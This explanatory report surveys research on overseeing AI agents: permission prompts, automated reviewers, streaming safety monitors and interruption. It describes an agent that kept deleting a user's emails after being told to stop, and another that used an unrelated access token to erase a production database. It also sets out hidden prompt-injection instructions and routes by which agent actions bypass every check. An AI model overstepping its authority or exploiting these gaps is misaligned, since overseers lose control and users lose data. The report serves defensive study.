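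In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

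The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through only six that they had refused. The testers refused about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

By those counts, these testers would also have added little as a second line of defence. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them. If the product had blocked every command that either auto mode or the testers flagged, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

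The study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline figures suggest. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people at different points, not from tracking anyone's attention over time. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, and may have taken less care than they would at work. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the result doesn't extend to ambiguous ones like those in Ji and colleagues' test. Anthropic designed and published the study while preparing to make the winning method its default. A reviewer who refused everything would score 100 percent, and the study doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused.

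People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach. The prompts were few, written in plain language and often about overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to pick one bad command out of a stream of routine ones.

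Yan's study also shows that people can override a guard model's correct warnings. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46 percent of what it flagged, and the group blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they blocked about 40 percent of the overreach.

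Asking less often helps only if the remaining questions are the important ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) bases this conclusion on simulated sessions in which every prompt made approval of the next one more likely. The best policy for when to ask depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the results don't establish one policy that works everywhere.

### How far to trust the automated reviewer

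Anthropic also supported its case for auto mode with evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. An action counted as serious if it was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

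The company also paid outsiders to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the classifier works, because even with no permission checks, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

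In a blog post that shares Anthropic's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is the better option. But he pointed out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

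Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode where a mistake would do serious damage. In March it wrote that the classifier improves on running without checks but is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The evidence supports this advice only if the review is deliberate. A user who sees a production change as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon would give it the kind of attention that caught about 5 percent of the planted commands.

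*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tend to either ask users for permission frequently or rely on a model reviewer that users have little or no control over.

### Harm spread over several calls

A check that judges one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence, as with the access key in the outage logs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is forbidden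 only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

The researchers tested whether people would notice such problems if the prompt told them more. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Two thirds of the unsafe requests could be recognised only from earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
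|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts brought a further gain, but it could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to answer it as the simplest one. A reviewer who faces dozens of prompts a day may not spend that time.

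Software can track the history instead. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which files the agent made from which sources and compares each proposed action with the user's original restriction. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of the record was missing and 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. When used to block actions, it cut the number of malicious runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120, and from 58 to 7 for another agent. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

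### Actions that never reach the check

Auto mode deliberately lets agents edit files in the project folder without review. In Ji and colleagues' test, these edits made up 36.8 percent of all actions that changed something. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying state files directly, which had much the same effect but was not reviewed. Counting these unreviewed edits, auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Auto mode now also reviews certain edits when the agent commits or pushes them. If an edit would make an automated build send a password elsewhere, for example, this review happens before the build runs.

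The sandbox in Codex creates a similar gap, since OpenAI's *Auto-review* covers an action only when the agent asks to go outside the sandbox. A harmful edit to a file the agent already has permission to change never reaches the reviewer.

Other actions take a route that the check's designers didn't cover. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them each of eight set-ups can cover, including one set-up with no check. A gateway, for example, can read in full each request sent over the network to a tool server, but a program that the agent starts on its own machine may connect to the internet without going through the gateway. A check inside the harness covers more paths, but not a background process that keeps running after its tool call has returned.

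Five of the 15 paths bypass every check outside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files, memory and the network. They include background processes, jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler to run later, and file or network operations that a tool's own code carries out directly. Combining several checks outside the kernel therefore doesn't cover these paths.

The researchers confirmed part of this by running 15 fixed actions through real products while a separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. With a permission check in the harness and a gateway in front of the tool servers, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. A kernel-level product checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Combining the two setups might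 cover 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers didn't run that combination.

A kernel-level check also has less context. It can detect that a program opened a particular file, but not which tool call caused this or what the user asked for. The measured runs covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the rest come from analyzing the designs. An action counts as "checked" if it passed a point where a rule could have stopped it, even if the check made the wrong decision.

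### Consequences that the request doesn't show

A command can be fully visible when it is checked without it being clear what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative approval prompts of this kind played a part in 31 of its 290 reports.

Sometimes the harness can supply the missing information. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, auto mode's classifier can judge the script's contents along with the command that runs it. Auto mode also blocks certain deletion commands if their target is a variable the classifier can't resolve, until the agent writes out the exact path. In the shop, the harness could fetch the order record and show the reviewer that order 5512 was a 40-dollar kettle.

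This doesn't work when the harmful code comes from elsewhere. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions include a command to download model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but the program it downloads copies all the data it can find and sends it to an attacker. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that would allow such harm.

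## Stopping text while it is being generated

Chat products usually stream an answer, displaying the text as the model writes it. Suppose the shop's agent starts to give a customer another customer's home address in a chat. The shop could hold each answer until it passes a check. It could display answers immediately and withdraw any that fail a later check. Or it could score the text as the model generates it and stop the model partway, which is a mid-stream stop.

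### Holding, withdrawing and stopping

Holding back an answer until all of it has been checked keeps harmful text from the reader whenever the check detects it, but the reader has to wait. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested answers that averaged 160 tokens, using a guard model that took 36 milliseconds per check. At 20 tokens per second, an answer of that length takes eight seconds to generate, so a reader who could have started almost at once waits just over eight seconds, nearly all of it for the model to finish.

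Withdrawing an answer avoids that wait. The product displays the answer as the model writes it, checks the finished text, and clears it from the screen if it fails. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that the harmful text reaches the user before the withdrawal. How much the user has read by then depends partly on the model's speed. At an ordinary reading pace of about four words a second, a customer reads about 32 words of a 120-word answer if the model takes eight seconds to write it, but only about four if it takes one second. A quick withdrawal can therefore spare people most of a harmful answer, unless they skip ahead, copy it or take a screenshot.

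A mid-stream stop limits the exposure to the text that appeared before the alarm, and it saves the computing time for the rest.

An address in a chat reply can't be taken back once the customer has read it. When the agent puts the same address in the body of an email, the text is part of a tool call, so the harness can discard it before anyone sees it, even after the agent has finished writing it.

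### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), a separate model that runs alongside the one writing the answer. For each new token, SCM uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score *c* between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful. A token counts as harmful if its score reaches a threshold *θ*. SCM stops the answer at the first token *i* for which

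(number of tokens up to *i* with *c* ≥ *θ*) ≥ *k*

The harmful tokens don't have to be next to each other.

For example, suppose the shop's agent writes two replies, where each word is one token and appears on the screen just before SCM scores it. The harmless reply is "Boiling water will kill any bacteria", and SCM wrongly scores "kill" above the threshold. The harmful reply is "You are a stupid, worthless liar", and SCM scores its last three words above the threshold.

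| *k* | Harmless reply | Insulting reply | Insulting words the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut off at "kill" | Cut off at "stupid" | 1 |
| 2 | Completed | Cut off at "worthless" | 2 |
| 3 | Completed | Cut off at "liar" | 3 |
| 4 | Completed | Completed, with no alarm | 3 |

Raising *k* from 1 to 2 removes the false alarm but lets one more insult through. Raising it to 4 makes SCM miss the insulting reply altogether.

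Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in their tests. As they raised *k*, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while the share of harmful answers that SCM caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent. They suggest a low *k* for filtering children's content and a higher one for customer service, where needless interruptions annoy users.

The right *k* also depends on the length of the answer, because the count of flagged tokens never goes down. Suppose SCM wrongly flags one harmless token in 200, at random, and stops at five flags. It would cut off about 5 percent of harmless 400-token answers, but about 90 percent of harmless 1,600-token answers. An operator whose agent writes long reports would need a higher *k*, or a rule that counts only recent tokens.

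A monitor also needs training on unfinished text. Li and colleagues trained a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to classify complete answers and then had it judge the text so far after every token. It caught 98 percent of harmful answers but also stopped 37 percent of harmless ones. The version of SCM built on the same model caught 97 percent and stopped only 2 percent of harmless ones. To train SCM, the researchers assembled about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on every word. A language model identified the harmful sentences, and a simple rule then marked their nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful.

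On average, SCM stopped a harmful answer after the first 18 percent of its tokens. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10 percent of their tokens, and over 80 percent within the first 30 percent.

### Alarms that come before the harm

An alarm that early may be triggered by the prompt rather than the answer. In Li and colleagues' collection, 99 percent of the harmful answers followed a harmful prompt, but so did 37 percent of the harmless ones. A monitor that used only the prompt could therefore catch 99 percent of harmful answers while stopping 37 percent of harmless ones. The classifier trained on complete answers performed almost exactly this way, which suggests that it was relying mostly on the prompt. SCM stopped far fewer harmless answers, so it must have used the answer as well. The first few words often show whether a model is refusing or complying, which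 could explain many of SCM's early stops.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and compared it with the point where each monitor intervened. SCM and another monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to stop before any harmful text had appeared. The rival system the researchers were promoting stopped closer to the marked point. If an answer is about to turn harmful, stopping early spares the reader all of the harm. But an early stop is a prediction, so the 18 percent figure doesn't measure how quickly SCM detects harmful text once it appears.

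Ordinary test collections can hide this problem. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a test of a monitor, built by the safety company Astroware AI, that scores every token. The test used 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays harmless. The first version of the monitor flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of the pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent. On the harmful answers, its first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. This was likely because only 2.2 percent of the nearly 145,000 harmful answers in its training data contained any harmless text before the harm.

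Further training on matched pairs helped, but there was a tradeoff between detecting mid-answer turns and scoring well on standard benchmarks. In one round of tests, a version that detected 72.6 percent of the turns scored 76.3 out of 100 on the benchmarks, while a compromise version scored 81.0 but detected only 47.6 percent. An operator who picks a monitor by its benchmark score may therefore get one that is worse at spotting the moment when an answer goes wrong.

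### Separate guard, probe and shared model

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model that labels each new token safe, controversial or unsafe. It raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial, so a single token can't stop an answer. To create the training labels, the developers had other models continue each harmful answer several times from every point. They labeled a point unsafe if at least 85 percent of its continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model, given only the text up to that point, also classified it as unsafe.

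The developers also collected 813 answers in which people had marked the first sentence that was unsafe or controversial. The monitor's first alarm fell within that sentence about 86 percent of the time. It did less well when the text included the reasoning that some models write before they answer, detecting about 67 percent of the unsafe content within 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

A separate guard model has to process every token again, which takes time and memory. A probe avoids most of that work by reusing the writing model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce at each token to encode the text so far. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a probe that feeds the hidden states from a few layers into a small network, which outputs one score for unsafe text and another for hallucination, meaning made-up or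 unsupported statements. The probe added less than 0.5 percent overhead in the developers' own set-up. But it needs access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a closed model over the internet can't add one itself.

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) describes an intermediate design called ToRA. A small add-on adapts the upper half of the writing model's layers so that a second pass through them judges safety instead of choosing the next token. The lower layers run only once, and both passes use the same stored record of the earlier text. When a model serves a single user, it spends most of each step loading its weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. ToRA loads the shared weights once for both passes, so the safety check adds little time.

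The researchers compared the three monitors on the 813 answers from Qwen3Guard's developers. The writing model was small, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the version of Qwen3Guard-Stream was also small. To limit false alarms, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent, or at most 1 percent, of 1,703 harmless answers.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
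| Unsafe answers detected, 5% budget | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Unsafe answers detected, 1% budget | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median detection delay, 5% budget | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Median detection delay, 1% budget | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Added time per token | 2.6 ms (86%) | 0.05 ms (1.6%) | 0.1 ms (3.5%) |

ToRA detected nearly as many unsafe answers as the separate guard model and added about a twenty-fifth as much delay. Over a 500-token answer, ToRA would add about 0.05 seconds and the guard model about 1.3 seconds.

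The choice of budget affected detection more than the choice of monitor did. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 answers are unsafe. At the 5 percent budget, Qwen3Guard-Stream would catch about 85 of them and cut off about 495 harmless answers. At the 1 percent budget, it would cut off only 99 harmless answers but catch only 61 unsafe ones. Its alarms would also come later, and 17 tokens can be enough for a name and a street address.

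The comparison has several weaknesses. On a separate set of harmless answers, the thresholds set for 5 percent false alarms produced 8.6 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8.3 percent for ToRA and 4.8 percent for SingProbe, so SingProbe's lower detection rate came with fewer false alarms. The test answers may also have favoured the other two monitors, because they came from Qwen3Guard's developers and ToRA had learned from Qwen3Guard-Stream to locate where harm begins. SingProbe did best on a benchmark from its own developers.

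The added time also depends on the set-up. The 86 percent comes from running a guard model as large as the writing model, on the same processor, for one user. If the writing model were larger and took 20 milliseconds per token, the same 2.6 milliseconds would add only 13 percent. On separate hardware, a guard model can score one token while the writing model produces the next. Lenin and colleagues note that the guard model then causes a delay only if it takes longer per token than the writing model.

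### Why half an answer misleads

A monitor that is accurate on finished answers can still miss most unsafe answers while they are being generated. When Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA only on labels for complete prompts and answers, it detected 19.9 percent of unsafe answers in the streaming test, compared with 83.5 percent when they also trained it on intermediate points. Its score on complete answers was almost the same with either kind of training.

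A monitor that reads unfinished text can raise false alarms and miss real harm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "how to overdose", which can set off an alarm at the last word even when the text is about preventing overdoses. A monitor can also miss harmful instructions when an attacker gets a model to hide them in innocent wording, because no single token looks dangerous and the meaning emerges only from a longer stretch of text.

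The researchers measured both errors with GPT-4o as the writing model. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.4 percent of harmless cases on sensitive topics and let 17.2 percent of attacks succeed. A version with 8 billion parameters wrongly blocked only 11.4 percent of the harmless cases but let 24.0 percent of attacks succeed. A related guard model that judged the prompt and the finished answer still made both errors, wrongly blocking 17.1 percent of the harmless cases and letting 30.3 percent of attacks succeed.

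Their own system, FreoStream, responds to an alarm by getting a second judgement. A copy of the guard model with extra training predicts in outline how the text will continue, reasons about the whole, and gives a verdict. As in Claude Code's auto mode, the system stops the model only if both judgements are unfavourable. The second judgement cut wrongful blocks from 28.7 to 7.2 percent, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 12.0 to 12.5 percent. However, the writing model keeps going during the second judgement, so a correct alarm takes effect later. If the product displays text immediately, the reader sees more of the harmful answer.

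### Releasing one sentence at a time

SentGuard, a system built by Yu and colleagues, holds tokens in a hidden buffer until they form a complete sentence. It then checks everything written so far and releases the sentence if it passes. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer. The check is therefore blocking for the reader but parallel for the model.

That overlap removes most of the delay. The average test answer had 16 pieces of about ten tokens each. If the model had to pause for every 36-millisecond check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds. With the overlap, only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. This works as long as writing ten tokens takes longer than checking them, up to about 280 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from a simulation and leave out the wait for the first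 sentence, which is about half a second at 20 tokens per second.

Across five sets of test answers, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of the unsafe ones within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of the safe ones. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 70 percent and 9 percent on the same sets. The two models were trained differently, so the sentence-by-sentence checks may explain only part of the gap. SentGuard flagged about 80 percent of unsafe answers at the first sentence. If the harm begins there but SentGuard flags the answer only at the second, the reader has already seen the first, so the 90.5 percent includes some answers that the buffer didn't fully hide.

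A buffer can also help a monitor that scores every token. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can't accept any leak on the most severe topics to hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a test with a 40-token buffer. When Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm, the system goes back to an earlier point and steers the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five retries. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, this raised the share of safe answers from 47.5 to 85.7 percent, but users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

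### From harmful text to an agent's actions

These methods also apply to text that an agent shows to people, such as chat replies and final reports. They are less useful for tool calls, because a pre-action check can examine the complete request before the harness executes it. Stopping the model halfway through writing the request therefore prevents no additional harm, though it does save time if the agent is writing a long file. Stopping early could also matter if the harness starts one tool call while the model is still writing the next.

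The detection rates don't apply to tool calls because the tests measure detection of harmful text, not side effects. Lenin and colleagues explicitly exclude tool calls and actions from their scope. A request to refund 400 dollars instead of 40 contains no harmful word to trigger an alarm. Even in the chat reply that reveals a customer's address, a text monitor may detect an address without being able to identify whose it is.

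The techniques could still be useful if an operator trained a probe on examples of agents' mistakes instead of harmful answers. SingProbe's hallucination score is already closer to what a shop needs, because an agent that announces a refund it never issued is making an unsupported statement. An operator would need to test any such monitor on agent runs.

A monitor can also check an agent's reasoning, where a model often explains what it is about to do before it writes the tool call. An alarm at that point would come before there was any request to execute. But Qwen3Guard-Stream was slower on reasoning text, and Lenin and colleagues didn't train their monitor on it at all. They note that a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

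Retrying after an alarm is also riskier for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot can discard unreleased text and start again, because nobody has seen it. Suppose the shop's agent issues a refund, and an alarm goes off while the agent is drafting the confirmation email. If the system rewinds the agent's text to a point before the refund, the payment still stands but the agent's context no longer contains any record of it, so the agent may issue the refund again.

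## Interrupting an agent partway through a task

When the harness interrupts a run, some of the agent's actions have usually taken effect and others haven't started. The harness can pause the run, add a message that corrects the agent, hand the task to a person, or end the run.

Suppose the shop's agent has refunded 40 dollars on order 5512 and is about to refund it again. Pausing the agent holds the second refund while someone checks it. Telling the agent that the refund has already gone through lets it move on to the confirmation email. Handing the task over gives a staff member the conversation and the record of the first refund. Ending the run also prevents the second refund, but the customer doesn't get a confirmation email.

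### Stopping between two tables

Stopping an agent partway through a task can create new problems. Suppose the shop asks its agent to move 10,000 orders from an old database table to a new one. The agent works in batches of 1,000, copying each batch into the new table and then deleting it from the old one. After six batches, an operator notices that the agent is losing the delivery notes and ends the run. The website still reads the old table, so 6,000 orders no longer appear on the site. If the operator instead stops the agent after it has copied a batch but before it has deleted the originals, 1,000 orders are in both tables, and restarting the job may copy them again.

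A safer plan is to copy everything, check the copy, switch the website over, and delete the old table last. The website then has a complete table to read no matter when the agent is interrupted. For a smaller job, the agent can use a database transaction, which applies either all of the changes or none. Neither method covers effects outside the database, such as an email to each customer whose order has moved.

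The harness could also wait for a safe point, such as the end of a batch, before it stops the agent. That suits a migration with a minor fault, but if the agent is deleting the wrong customers' records, it will delete more of them during the wait.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or credit scoring, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For these uses, the requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

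### When the agent doesn't stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email after it had done well on a small test inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she had told it to seek her approval, but it started deleting emails without asking and carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop. She had sent those commands from her phone. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

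Yue believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model. Compaction removed the instruction to ask first. A permission rule in the harness can't be lost this way, unlike an instruction that exists only in the conversation.

A typed "stop" has a similar weakness, because it is just more text in the model's context and the model may not act on it. A stop control is more dependable if the harness blocks all further tool calls, whatever the model writes, and if the user can reach it from a phone. Even then, it may not end background processes or scheduled jobs that the agent has started.

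### Nine seconds

Even when a stop control works, an agent can do serious damage before anyone uses it. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder complains that the hosting company, Railway, let a single API call erase the data and its backups without confirmation.

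Nine seconds is very little time for a person to intervene. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer even the simplest approval prompt, and someone watching an agent's log would first have to notice the command. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder writes that he had notified Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. That is quick for a company, but 10 minutes is more than 60 times as long as the deletion took.

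A faster observer probably wouldn't have saved the database either, unless they had stopped the agent before it sent the request. According to Railway's side of the story, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the request was valid, so Railway's system carried it out immediately, and at the time there was no way to undo it.

The agent had earlier found an access token on the user's computer, which it used to call Railway directly. The founder wrote that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could delete production data. A monitor could have paused the run when the agent picked up a credential unrelated to its task, before there was any request to delete anything.

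Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. It also changed its system so that deletions requested by a program can be reversed for 48 hours, as deletions made through its website already could. With that delay, the founder's ten-minute response would have been fast enough to reverse the deletion.

### How often people interrupt

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured the share of turns in which people interrupt Claude Code. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving its actions in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users.

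Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which give people more reasons to interrupt.

People say they interrupt agents mostly to redirect the work, not to prevent harm. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 65 percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54 percent because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

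An agent can also interrupt itself to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse among the Claude Code sessions in a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions. Users interrupted about 4.5 percent of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent. The collection covers open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, and most of it is more recent than Anthropic's data. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so neither result shows how often agents ask for help in general.

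Users in the same collection objected after roughly 46 percent of turns, with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. They were about ten times as likely to do this as to interrupt a turn. Half of all turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

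### Errors that agents fix themselves

An agent that has made a mistake may be about to correct it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs and found 1,403 errors. The agents resolved 725 of these, or 52 percent, without outside help. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation.

In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

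| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Resolved by the agent | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
| Median steps from error to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The gap between the two columns may come from differences in setup and annotation rather than from the web. The desktop runs, some of which were in a browser, used three models from Anthropic and Moonshot. The web runs used GPT-5 with different software, and annotators had no screenshots of them to check.

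On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6 percent of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9 percent. The gap was about as large when the researchers compared the models on the same tasks. A rule for interrupting that suits one model may therefore interrupt its successor too often.

These figures support waiting a few steps before interrupting, but only if the agent can't do lasting harm in the meantime. Recovery here means the agent got past the error, even if it didn't undo every consequence, such as an email sent to the wrong customer. The medians exclude errors the agent never resolved, so they don't show how long to wait before giving up.

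Agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they resolved every error. When they resolved only some, they completed 18.0 percent, about the same as when they resolved none (20.6 percent).

Duan and colleagues also built a system that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified between 59 and 75 percent of the errors that the agent would not resolve. Its predictions that an error would persist were right about 70 percent of the time, so about three in ten interruptions based on them would have stopped an agent that was going to recover anyway.

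The results would probably be worse in practice, because the researchers told the system where each error was, whereas a live monitor would have to find it first. They also never interrupted a run, so they can't say whether doing so would have rescued the runs that the agents failed to save.

### Why accurate warnings can make results worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) interrupted running agents and usually made them less successful. They trained a small guard model, called a critic, to read a run in progress and estimate its chance of failing. On tasks it hadn't seen before, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it would rate the failing one as riskier 94 percent of the time.

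When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60 percent, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The researchers tested both methods with and without a statistical correction for the critic's overconfidence, making four versions.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without the critic, followed by the result for the best of the four versions.

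| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that require several documents) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 64.0 → 38.5 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 18.9 → 14.5 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 46.7 → 16.7 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 5.8 → 8.6 | 14.7 → 15.8 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

Even with the best version picked afterwards, the critic never improved results on the first two sets of tasks, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 percentage points on both. The critic helped only on the household chores, where the agents nearly always failed, and only Qwen-3-8B's gain was clearly more than chance. The GAIA results come from only 30 tasks, so the exact sizes of the losses there are uncertain.

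An interruption can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also spoil one that was going to succeed. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, *r* the share of those that interruptions rescue, and *d* the share of successful runs that they spoil. The change in the success rate is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests and fails on 100 of them. A monitor that prevents 30 percent of the failures saves 30 requests. If it also turns 5 percent of the 900 successes into failures, it loses 45, leaving the shop with 15 fewer successes overall. Interruptions raise the success rate only if the agent's original failure rate, *p*, is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures the monitor prevents and *d* is the share of successes it spoils. Here that threshold is about 14 percent, and the agent fails only 10 percent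 of the time. Better agents are harder for a monitor to improve because they have fewer failures to prevent and more successes to spoil.

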